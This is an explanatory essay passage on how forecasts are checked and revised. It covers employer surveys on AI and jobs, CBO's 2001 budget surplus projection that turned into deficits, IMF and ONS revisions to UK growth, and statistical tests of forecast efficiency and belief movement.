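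Even a perfect count of jobs would not show whether the forecasts were right. Employment totals include small firms, informal work and roles for which the Forum had too few answers, and they reflect everything that happened to the economy. The 2018 and 2020 forecasts were about jobs that a new division of labour between people and machines would displace or create. Checking them would require knowing, for example, how many cashiers shops would have employed in 2025 without self-service tills, which no statistical office can count.

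Gross flows don't help either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts job gains and losses at American private employers that add up to more than 11 per cent of employment in a single quarter, while the Forum's churn is about 22 per cent over five years. The Bureau includes seasonal work and ordinary ups and downs, but the Forum tries to measure only lasting changes in the structure of the workforce.

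### How well employers predict their own headcount

Because the totals are so hard to check, the best available test is whether employers know their own plans, and over a year they do fairly well. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, studied a monthly survey of about 1,750 American firms and found that a firm's expected growth strongly predicts its actual growth. Firms that said they were less certain also made larger errors, so executives seem to have some idea of how reliable their forecasts are.

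A small average error can hide large errors by individual firms. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) compares British firms' expectations with what happened the following year. For employment, the average error was zero in retail, 2 per cent in electronics and 5 per cent in restaurants. But individual firms' errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44 respectively on a logarithmic scale, or very roughly 20 to 45 per cent of a firm's staff.

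If the 803 employers in the Forum's 2023 survey each made an error with a spread of 35 per cent, and their errors were independent, the average would still be uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with a net rate of −2.1 per cent that year. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because the Forum's forecasts cover five years rather than one. It also ignores shared errors, such as those caused by an unexpected recession, which don't cancel out however many companies answer.

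Expectations about AI have a short and rather poor record. Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region, and in 2025 it asked those using AI what they planned for the next six months. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported the answers. A year later, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), on the same blog, reported what firms had done in the previous six months.

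| AI-using service firms | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off staff because of AI | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI | nearly 25% | about 15% |
| Hired more people because of AI | 10–15% | about 13% |

Firms expected about three times as many layoffs as they later reported, but they were about right on extra hiring. They had also overestimated layoffs the year before. In August 2024 about 13 per cent of firms expected layoffs, and in August 2025 only 1 per cent reported any.

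The comparison is looser than it looks because the periods don't overlap. Firms answering in August 2025 looked ahead to about February 2026, while those answering in August 2026 looked back to about the same month. Layoffs in the autumn of 2025 therefore appear in neither set of answers. The group of firms also changed, since the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 to 61 per cent in the meantime. The figures are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many people lost their jobs.

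*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found a similar gap between experience and expectation. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 per cent said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, which would be about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries.

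A minority of firms account for that average. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same research, reports that roughly 60 per cent of executives expect no effect on jobs. About 15 per cent expect a cut of less than 5 per cent, and about 5 per cent expect a larger one. Slightly more than 5 per cent expect an increase.

Executives in this survey expect AI to reduce jobs on balance, while the Forum's latest edition projects a gain of 0.4 million. Company size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at larger firms expect deeper cuts, and the Forum surveys mostly large firms. But Yotzov and colleagues surveyed four rich economies and asked directly how AI would change headcount. The Forum surveyed 55 economies and asked companies to name the trends behind their growing and declining roles. A company that names AI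 as a reason for both shrinking its clerical teams and hiring data specialists adds to the Forum's counts of both jobs lost and jobs created.

The sign also depends on who answers within a firm. When the researchers asked American employees the same question, the employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Nobody will know before 2028 whether the executives or the employees were closer. The record so far gives reason for caution about forecasts of cuts, but it covers only the early years of a technology that firms are still adopting quickly.

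Yotzov and colleagues point out that their survey leaves out jobs at new companies, as well as jobs that appear because higher productivity makes people richer and they spend more. The Forum's survey of established employers also leaves out jobs at new companies. Americans have been founding businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, so this omission could be large.

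## The United States budget projection that turned from surplus to deficit

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the non-partisan agency that prepares budget estimates for the US Congress. Unlike the World Economic Forum, it repeatedly projects the same years and publishes the reasons for each change.

In January 2001, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* projected a total surplus of $5,610 billion for fiscal years 2002 to 2011. (Each US fiscal year begins the previous October.) In May 2011, CBO (2011) reported a total deficit of $6,239 billion for the same period, including its estimate for the year still in progress. The budget was in deficit in all ten years, and the total was $11.8 trillion below the 2001 projection.

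### What the baseline assumes

CBO's figure was a baseline projection, which estimates revenue and spending if current policy continues. For taxes and benefit programmes, CBO assumes that the law stays as it is. Congress approves other spending, such as the defence budget, one year at a time, so it has no permanent law to extend. For this "discretionary" spending, CBO takes the current year's amount and raises it with inflation. If CBO had instead held discretionary spending flat in dollars, the 2001 projection would have shown a larger ten-year surplus of $6.8 trillion.

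CBO wrote in the same report that the baseline is not "realistic", because tax and spending policies will change. The projection can therefore be far off even if CBO makes no forecasting errors. For 2007, CBO projected a surplus of $573 billion, and the government ran a deficit of $161 billion. According to CBO's 2011 accounting, new laws account for $723 billion of the gap and everything else for $11 billion, a net figure in which some errors offset each other.

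Unlike a forecast for a single year, the ten-year total covers a period that moves forward over time. The total projected in January 2001 was about $1 trillion higher than in July 2000, and about $600 billion of the increase came from replacing 2001 with 2011, a year with a much larger projected surplus. Over the years that both editions covered, the projection improved by $441 billion. CBO uses this second comparison to explain the changes between editions.

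### From surplus to deficit in three categories

CBO sorts each change into three causes. Legislative changes are the effects of new laws, including the interest on any extra debt. Economic changes come from a new forecast of growth, inflation, interest rates and similar measures. Technical changes are the rest, such as a change in the number of eligible people who claim a benefit. Between July 2000 and January 2001, new laws lowered the projected surplus by $598 billion, economic changes raised it by $980 billion and technical changes raised it by $59 billion.

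For its 2011 retrospective, CBO added up ten years of these changes, with economic and technical causes combined:

| | Billions of dollars, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | +5,610 |
| New laws: revenue, mostly tax cuts | −2,808 |
| New laws: discretionary spending | −2,945 |
| New laws: benefits and other mandatory spending | −1,392 |
| New laws: interest on the extra debt | −1,375 |
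| Economic and technical: revenue | −3,412 |
| Economic and technical: spending | +83 |
| Result as estimated in May 2011 | −6,239 |

New laws account for 72 per cent of the swing. The table implies a surplus of about $2.3 trillion without them, and a deficit of about $2.9 trillion if they had been the only change. Legislation alone was therefore enough to turn the projected surplus into a deficit, but the economic and technical changes together were not.

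By January 2002 the projected surplus for the same decade had fallen to $1.6 trillion, and CBO attributed $2.4 trillion of the $4 trillion drop to legislation. By January 2005 the projection for those years was a deficit of $2.6 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *Baseline Budget Projections* (2005) attributed about 60 per cent of the fall up to then to policy, a third to technical revisions and less than a tenth to the recession of 2001.

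### Where wars, recessions and bank rescues land

Congress pays for wars mainly through discretionary spending, so the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan counts as legislation. CBO's retrospective does not list that cost separately but includes it in the $2,945 billion, along with every other increase above inflation in the budgets that Congress sets each year. *Baseline Budget Projections* (Labonte 2002), an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper, also counted the spending that followed the September 11 attacks as a policy change.

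A recession affects all three categories. The fall in tax receipts from lower wages and profits counts as economic. CBO treats changes in tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) as technical, because its economic forecast does not directly determine those gains. A stimulus package passed by Congress counts as legislative. The stimulus acts of 2008 and 2009 and the bank rescue of 2008 together account for $851 billion of the legislative total, and Congress would hardly have passed them in a boom. So the 72 per cent measures what Congress enacted, including its responses to events it did not choose.

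The bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, also shows how an error in a law's estimated cost can later be corrected under another category. CBO first estimated the program's cost at $189 billion, and the table still counts that amount as legislative. By March 2011 the estimate had fallen to $19 billion. CBO recorded the reduction as a technical change, so the table overstates the cost of legislation by about $170 billion and makes technical changes look more favourable than they were.

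The split between spending and tax cuts also depends on how interest is counted. A chart from Senator Grassley's office, *Source of Deficit 2002-2011*, attributes 48.6 per cent of the swing to "higher spending", using the version of the accounting that CBO (2012) updated with actual results for 2011. The 2011 table gives almost the same share, but only if all the interest counts as spending, including interest on money borrowed because of tax cuts. Dividing the interest in proportion to the direct cost of the laws would move about $540 billion from spending to tax cuts. Spending's share would fall to 44 per cent, and the share of tax laws would rise from 24 to 28 per cent.

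Readers can also mistake a change of method for new information. In January 2001 the economic category combined a new way of calculating how much capital contributes to growth with new data on investment.

CBO calls the retrospective "only a very rough approximation". It estimated each law's effect once, around the time of enactment and against the baseline at that time, and never recalculated it. The amount attributed to each cause therefore depends on the order in which the causes occurred. A tax cut that Congress passes before a recession gets a larger estimated cost than the same cut would get afterwards, when there is less income to tax.

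### How accurate CBO is, apart from Congress

CBO publishes regular studies of its own errors, and it first adjusts for the estimated effects of laws passed after each projection. The 2001 report included one, covering projections made between 1981 and 1999. The average error, ignoring its direction, rose from 0.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for the year in progress to 3.1 per cent five years later. Applying those averages to the GDP that CBO expected in 2001 gives a standard for judging the famous projection:

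| Fiscal year | Average past error, share of GDP | Same, in billions | Actual error without new laws, billions | Total miss, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.5% | 52 | 68 | 153 |
| 2002 | 1.1% | 120 | 321 | 471 |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 195 | 372 | 737 |
| 2004 | 2.1% | 253 | 290 | 810 |
| 2005 | 2.6% | 329 | 209 | 751 |
| 2006 | 3.1% | 412 | 120 | 753 |

By this standard the projection was bad for 2002 and 2003, when it failed to anticipate a recession and a collapse in tax receipts. It was better than average for 2005 and 2006. The total error, which is what most people remember, was far larger in every year than the error measured this way.

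CBO also published a pessimistic scenario in 2001, which assumed that productivity growth would fall back to its old rate, tax receipts would weaken and health costs would rise faster. That scenario still showed a surplus of $1.6 trillion over the ten years. Without the new laws, the actual outcome would have been between the pessimistic scenario and the baseline.

CBO's record since then has been mixed. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections Shows Need for Congress* (2019), drawing on a CBO evaluation, reported a two-thirds chance that a deficit would fall within 1.1 per cent of GDP of the projection for the coming year, and within 1.9 per cent for the sixth year. It also reported that long-range projections had improved since 2000. CBO (2024) found that its deficit projections between 1984 and 2023 were less accurate at longer range and tended to be too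 high. By contrast, CBO told Congress that its May 2022 projection underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 per cent of GDP, more than three times the usual error for the coming year.

The June 2024 projection for 2025 was off by 0.7 per cent of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1 per cent. More than half of the 2025 error came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because President Trump raised tariffs after taking office (CBO 2026). CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions, but its accuracy studies count them as errors because they adjust for the actions of Congress and not those of presidents.

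### The 2026 baseline and its bridge

In its February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion in 2026, rising to $3.1 trillion in 2036. Projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 total $1.4 trillion more than in the January 2025 edition. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), legislation added $3.4 trillion to the total, economic changes added $0.7 trillion and technical changes removed $2.7 trillion.

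The changes CBO labels "technical" can be much larger than small corrections to a spreadsheet. CBO's method puts the new tariff revenue in that category, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually*. The tariffs were one of the largest tax increases in decades, but they counted as technical because the president imposed them without a new law.

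CBO also grouped the effects by policy, including each policy's effects on the economy and on interest. The tax and spending act of July 2025 added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, immigration measures added $0.5 trillion and tariffs removed $3.0 trillion. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* describes the same $1.4 trillion a third way, as mostly additional interest ($1.2 trillion). All three descriptions are correct, so a politician could cite whichever one supports their argument.

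The tariff revenue did not last, because the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said in April that the ruling alone would add $2 trillion to deficits over a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion* (2026). The $1.1 trillion covers recent tariff changes together, and Swagel said CBO was not yet ready to make a proper long-term estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that by August CBO had raised its projection of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, almost entirely because of lost revenue. A court ruling isn't legislation either, so CBO will presumably record the loss of the tariffs as a technical change too.

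The effect of ordinary economic uncertainty looks modest compared with that of these decisions. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* tested four unfavourable economic scenarios, and each added between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion.

### Laws that expire on paper

The most common objection to the baseline is that CBO has to assume temporary tax cuts will end on schedule, although Congress often extends them. In February 2024 CBO therefore assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would expire, and it projected deficits of $20.0 trillion over ten years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2024 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024). The Committee's own alternative scenario came to about $26 trillion. Congress extended most of the cuts in 2025, so much of the deterioration in the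 next bridge came from keeping existing tax rates.

The rules also treat spending and taxes differently. As CBO described them in 2001, the baseline assumed that many expiring spending programmes would continue but that most expiring tax cuts would lapse, including those that Congress had routinely renewed.

The National Taxpayers Union argues that projections would be much more accurate with a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that existing policies continue. This baseline would probably bring the headline figure closer to the outcome. But the error figures the organisation cites already adjust for new laws, so they aren't evidence for its proposal.

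Extending current policy on discretionary spending can also mislead. In 2024 Congress approved $95 billion of emergency aid for Ukraine, Israel and countries in the Indo-Pacific. The rules required CBO to assume the same aid every year, adjusted for inflation, which added $0.9 trillion to projected spending through 2034.

CBO replies that the baseline exists to measure the cost of proposals, and that guessing future laws would spoil it for that purpose. If the baseline already assumed that a tax cut would continue, a bill to extend it would seem to cost nothing. CBO publishes alternatives for readers who want to know where the budget is likely to go. *The 2012 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2012), for example, set CBO's extended baseline beside an "alternative fiscal scenario". For the 2025 act, CBO estimated that making ten temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion, according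 to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. I think CBO's answer is a good one for anyone who reads past the headline, which always comes from the baseline.

### The allowance for AI

CBO's 2026 projections include a small effect of AI on productivity. CBO (2026) expected generative AI to support growth in 2027 and 2028, and in the February baseline it listed wider adoption of the technology as a source of faster productivity growth in later years. Lawder and Cowan of Reuters put the effect at about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

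Over ten years that makes the economy about 1 per cent larger, or roughly $460 billion in 2036. At the share of GDP that CBO expects the government to collect, the extra output would bring in about $80 billion in revenue, against a deficit of $3.1 trillion.

The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes a CBO projection in which productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, and debt in 2055 is 113 per cent of GDP instead of 156 per cent. Both figures predate the 2025 tax act.

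In 2001, after the productivity boom of the late 1990s, CBO assumed that output per hour would grow by about 2.7 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 1974 and 1995. That increase was about twelve times its allowance for AI, though the two measures aren't identical.

If CBO raises its estimate of AI's effect on growth, the change will appear in the bridge as economic. Extra tax from a stock-market boom in AI companies would mostly count as technical. CBO suspects something similar happened in 2025, when share prices rose much more than it had expected and income tax receipts were $163 billion above its June 2024 projection.

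## How growth forecasts are revised, and how to test the revisions

The International Monetary Fund's forecast for the British economy in 2023 changed sign twice in seven months. In October 2022 the IMF expected growth of 0.3 per cent. In January its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2023) forecast a contraction of 0.6 per cent, and by late May the forecast was growth of 0.4 per cent. All three forecasts were for the same country and calendar year, so the changes are revisions in the strict sense.

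| Published | UK growth in 2023 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | +0.3% (forecast) | – |
| January 2023 | −0.6% (forecast) | −0.9 |
| April 2023 | −0.3% (forecast) | +0.3 |
| May 2023 | +0.4% (forecast) | +0.7 |
| July 2023 | +0.4% (forecast) | 0 |
| July 2024 | +0.1% (estimate) | −0.3 |
| Before August 2026 | +0.3% (estimate) | +0.2 |
| August 2026 | +0.4% (estimate) | +0.1 |

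The January forecast made headlines because Britain was the only advanced economy that the IMF expected to shrink. The IMF blamed tighter budgets, higher interest rates and energy bills, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK to be only developed economy to shrink in 2023* (2023). By April, the IMF expected a shallower contraction in Britain and a slight one in Germany too, Reuters (2023) reported. On 23 May the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2023), announced in *Opening Remarks by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* that the forecast for Britain had risen to growth of 0.4 per cent. She credited cheaper energy and the government's steps to calm financial markets. In July the IMF also mentioned lower uncertainty about Brexit and the fading of that spring's banking troubles, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMF sticks with forecast for limited UK growth in 2023* (2023).

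Most of these reasons are new information in the ordinary sense. But they come without amounts, so an outsider can't break a revision down by cause, as the Congressional Budget Office does for its US budget projections.

It is also hard to say which edition was best, because estimates of actual growth are revised too. IMF (2024) put actual growth in 2023 at 0.1 per cent, which made the October 2022 forecast the closest of the five. Two years later the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles Britain's GDP figures, raised its own estimate for 2023 from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent (ONS, 2026), the same figure as the May 2023 forecast.

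### The past changes too

Until September 2023, official figures put Britain's economy 1.2 per cent smaller at the end of 2021 than at the end of 2019, just before the pandemic. ONS (2023) then revised this to 0.6 per cent larger. BusinessLIVE reported in *UK economy surpassed its pre-pandemic size earlier than previously thought* (2023) that the revision dated Britain's recovery more than a year and a half earlier and put Britain ahead of Germany, France and Italy at the end of 2021.

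The reason is how statisticians measure GDP. A firm contributes its value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it used up in production. GDP is therefore a net figure, with the same weakness as net jobs or a budget balance. The ONS learns firms' turnover within weeks, but their input costs only much later, from annual surveys. Until then, it assumes that inputs take the same share of output as in the last year with full data.

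An invented shop sold £100,000 of goods and services last year and used £50,000 of inputs, so its value added was £50,000. This year it sells £110,000. At last year's ratio of value added to sales, its value added comes to £55,000, a rise of 10 per cent. If the annual survey later shows that the shop used only £52,000 of inputs, value added was £58,000, a rise of 16 per cent.

The actual corrections for 2021 were sometimes larger than this. For retail, the ONS replaced turnover with a more detailed estimate of shops' margins, and revised the sector's growth that year from 1.5 to 10.8 per cent. It revised growth in services as a whole from 7.0 to 10.9 per cent. Two quarters account for most of the change in the estimated size of the economy at the end of 2021. The fall in the second quarter of 2020 was revised from 21.0 to 20.3 per cent, and the rise in the second quarter of 2021 from 6.5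 to 7.3 per cent.

The comparison with Germany, France and Italy was less reliable than it looked, because Britain was among the first countries to put 2021 through this full reconciliation. The ONS cautioned that Britain's ranking would probably change once others had done the same. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, found that Canada, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands had also substantially revised their growth for 2021.

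Estimates of a recession can change years after it ends. The ONS had dated Britain's recovery from the 2008 recession to the second quarter of 2013. In 2023 it changed the date to the third quarter, and in 2026 it changed the date back to the second.

*Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* (Walton and Dey-Chowdhury, 2026) compares the ONS's first estimate of each quarter's growth, published about six weeks after the quarter ends, with its estimate three years later. Since 2000, the gap has averaged 0.2 percentage points in ordinary times, when quarterly growth averaged 0.5 per cent, and 0.5 points during the last two recessions and recoveries, when growth averaged 0.1 per cent. The sign of the first estimate is therefore least reliable around recessions, when people care about it most. The ONS is investigating whether it could use tax records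 to measure input costs nearly two years sooner.

Forecasters start from these estimates, so errors in the estimates carry over into the forecasts. The IMF's *United Kingdom 2023 Article IV Consultation* (2023), published that July, used a figure of 7.6 per cent for growth in 2021. Less than two months later, the ONS revised that figure to 8.7 per cent.

### News or noise

A statistician's first estimate is a kind of forecast of the final one, and its revisions can be good or bad in the same way. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, contrasted two possibilities. If p is the preliminary estimate and y the final one, then

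- under "news", y = p + v, where v is information that arrived later and has nothing to do with p;
- under "noise", p = y + u, where u is a measurement error that has nothing to do with y.

Suppose that true growth is either 2 or 4 per cent, with equal chances, and that the raw data are equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The raw reading is then 1, 3 or 5. If the statisticians publish that reading, their figures contain noise, and anyone who sees a 5 knows that the truth is 4 and that the figure will be revised down. If they instead publish their best guess given the reading, they will print 2, 3 or 4. The 2 and the 4 are correct, and the 3 is equally likely to be revised up or down, so all the revisions are news.

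If revisions remove noise, first estimates vary more than final ones, and high first estimates tend to be revised down. If revisions reflect news, final estimates vary more, and the first estimate does not help predict the direction of its revision.

Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to American gross national product, a close relative of GDP, were large but not forecastable, so a statistical agency can make big revisions and still have used its information well. If the first estimate showed no growth in a quarter, there was an 80 per cent chance that the final figure would be between −2.8 and +2.8 per cent at an annual rate, a range that includes both a recession and a healthy expansion. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, put the average revision between 1974 and 1984 at 1.6 percentage points, compared with average growth of 2.9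 per cent, and noted that early estimates sometimes had the wrong sign.

The British record is close to this ideal. ONS figures from October 2025 show that the average gap between the first estimate of a quarter's growth and the estimate three years later fell from 1.0 point in the 1970s to 0.2 in the 2010s. Revisions since 1961 have averaged 0.1 points upward, which is just large enough to be statistically significant. Since 2000 there has been no significant bias.

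However, many studies find GDP revisions predictable, which makes them noise (Asimakopoulos et al., 2024). *GDP Revisions are Not Cool* (Asimakopoulos, Lalik and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to statistical agencies' wish to appear reliable, which gives them a reason to limit revisions to headline GDP while they revise its components, such as investment or trade, more freely. The paper uses the pattern of component revisions to forecast GDP better.

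### Weak efficiency

The same reasoning gives a test for forecasters. Let f_t be the forecast of a fixed target in edition t, and let r_t = f_t − f_(t−1) be the revision. If the forecaster used everything they knew in the previous forecast, r_t can only reflect what they have learned since. They already knew the previous revision, r_(t−1), so it can't help to predict r_t. A forecast is weakly efficient if its past revisions predict neither its next revision nor its final error.

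Economists usually test this by fitting the line

r_t = β + λ r_(t−1) + u_t

where u_t is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Efficiency requires λ to be zero. A positive λ means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative λ means that they tend to reverse.

In an invented example, a forecaster expects growth of 2 per cent until new evidence justifies only 1 per cent. An efficient forecaster publishes 1 per cent in the next edition. A cautious one closes half the remaining gap in each edition, publishing 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. Its revisions are −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, so each is half the size of the last and λ is 0.5. A reader who noticed the pattern could beat the forecaster by doubling each revision.

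Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices for this kind of smoothing, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. If the forecasts had been efficient, about half the correlations would have been negative. The tests probably weren't independent, since one recession or oil shock can affect many forecasts at once, but the result is still lopsided. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction.

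(The vocabulary can confuse anyone who looks up the original. In the 1985 version of his paper, Nordhaus used "fixed-horizon" for repeated forecasts of one event, which economists now usually call "fixed-event" forecasts.)

An institution may smooth its revisions, spreading a big change over several forecasts, because a big revision can look like an admission that the last forecast was bad, and a big revision followed by a reversal looks worse. Monthly survey averages also adjust gradually because some forecasters update their numbers only once a quarter, so the same news enters the average over several months.

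A run of revisions in one direction is evidence of smoothing only when the publisher is trying to predict the outcome. The Congressional Budget Office's projection for 2002 to 2011 kept getting worse mostly because Congress passed new laws, and the office deliberately leaves future legislation out of its baseline.

The British forecast for 2023 gives far too little data for the test. The IMF's revisions were −0.9, +0.3, +0.7 and 0, so there was one reversal, one continuation and one edition with no change.

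### Slow averages, overreacting individuals

Much of the evidence for smoothing comes from averages of many forecasters, which can behave quite differently from the individual forecasts. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) tested whether the latest revision to the average forecast of American inflation predicts the remaining error, which is the outcome minus the new forecast. For an efficient forecast the coefficient should be zero, but they estimated about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically came in another 1.2 points above it. The forecasters as a group had moved 1 / (1 + 1.2), or about 45 per cent, of the distance they should have.

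*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to a wider set of economic and financial forecasts, both individual and average. The averages again reacted too little to news, but individual forecasters typically reacted too much, so one who had raised a forecast sharply tended to have raised it too far.

Both can hold because each forecaster has different information. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, but it will be 4. Each forecaster sees a private clue, and the clues are so unreliable that forecasters should move only a third of the way towards what their clue suggests. They overreact and move half of the way. A forecaster whose clue suggests 8 per cent therefore forecasts 5, which is too high.

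Across the whole group, though, the errors in the clues cancel out and the average clue is 4, so the average forecast rises from 2 to 3, which is still one point too low. Each forecaster has overreacted to a single poor clue, but the hundred clues combined are very accurate, and no forecaster has seen them all. With these numbers, the coefficient is +1 for the average forecast and about −0.33 for individual forecasts.

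When a survey average creeps in one direction edition after edition, its members may all still be updating quickly. Other things being equal, a large revision by one forecaster deserves some scepticism, while a large revision in the survey average is more likely to be too small.

### How far a probability ought to move

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as a 35 per cent chance of recession. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check whether such a forecast moves too much or too little without knowing anything about the news behind it. It rests on two quantities:

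- Movement is the sum of the squared changes, (p_(t+1) − p_t)², over all the editions.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p). It is largest at 50 per cent, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0 or 100 per cent.

If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so on average they change their mind only as much as they learn.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from p to p′, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

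(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A correct forecast includes all the evidence so far, so the average of the possible next values p′ is p. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average at every step.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the probability of getting two heads, which starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is a tail, the probability drops to zero and stays there, so movement is 1/16. If the first toss is a head, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100, and movement is 5/16 either way. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75.

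Suppose a forecast goes from 50 per cent to 30, 60, 40 and then 70. The changes are −0.2, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.3, so movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.26. Uncertainty falls by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Movement is more than six times what the gain in certainty seems to justify.

But we can conclude very little from one path, because the equality holds only on average. A good forecaster will sometimes see evidence that points one way and then the other. For a forecast that starts at 50 per cent and ends when the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct forecaster's total movement will exceed 2.07 at most 5 per cent of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. In the example, total movement is 0.35 if the event happens and the forecast goes from 70 to 100 per cent, and 0.75 if it doesn't, both well below either cutoff.

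The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about a dozen paths like this one. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20 per cent more than they should have. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should have, once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

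Their test and Nordhaus's detect different faults. Forecasts move too much when they keep returning towards 50 per cent, as they do when people forget older evidence or overreact to the latest. Forecasts move too little when people cling to a first impression or underreact to each new fact.

To test revisions to an ordinary growth forecast, the reader also has to know how uncertain the forecaster was, because the expected movement of point forecasts equals the expected fall in variance. A probability has to stay between 0 and 100 per cent, but growth has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of point forecasts, however wild, could be normal for some kind of uncertain quantity.

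The squared revisions to the British forecast for 2023 add up to 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 1.39. About that much movement would be expected if the October 2022 forecast had a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, the square root of 1.39. That seems reasonable for a forecast of the following year's growth made during an energy crisis. The two changes of sign look erratic mainly because the forecast was so close to zero.

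### Forecasts that drift for good reasons

A weakly efficient forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Today's forecast has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, but those possibilities don't have to be symmetrical. A forecast can be very likely to fall slightly, as long as there is a small chance that it will rise a lot.

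When a question has a deadline, the right forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any given month, and the question is whether it will collapse within a year. The right forecast at the start is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5 per cent. If the government survives the first month, only 11 months remain and the right forecast is 19.9 per cent. There is a 98 per cent chance of this 1.6-point drop and a 2 per cent chance of a 78.5-point jump to 100 per cent, so the expected change is zero.

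In most cases the government survives, and the published forecast falls from 21.5 per cent to zero in twelve small steps. A forecaster who tried to get ahead of this decline by starting at 5 per cent would be wrong far too often, even though the steady fall looks like sluggish updating. The movement test would also mislead anyone who applied it to this single path, because movement is only 0.004 while uncertainty falls by 0.169. The rest of the movement occurs in the minority of cases where the government collapses and the forecast jumps to 100 per cent.

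Lewis gives a second reason for drift that doesn't depend on a deadline. In January 2022 a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of re-election as president of France. If he was the favourite, the next piece of evidence was more likely to be good news for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63 per cent, while bad news, which was more surprising, might lower it to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average forecast is still 60 per cent, but the forecast goes up two times out of three.

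Forecasts of dates can drift too. If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it does, each year that passes without it pushes the expected date a year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising.

Growth forecasts are probably lopsided in some of the same ways, because recessions are rare and steep. A careful forecaster might raise the coming year's figure a little with each month that passes without a shock, and cut it heavily on the rare occasions when one hits. A researcher who tests only the quiet years would find a string of small upgrades and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was smoothing. Nordhaus's test is still valid in principle, because the rare large cuts bring the correlation back to zero, but the sample has to be long enough to contain them.

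Lewis suggests checking calibration instead, that is, whether events that a forecaster calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Sluggish forecasters should look increasingly underconfident as they update, because each new forecast falls further behind the evidence. Like the other tests, this one needs a long record across many questions. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters mostly overreact to the latest information, which fits the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among forecasters of world events.

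## Antarctica's projected effect on sea level in successive climate assessments

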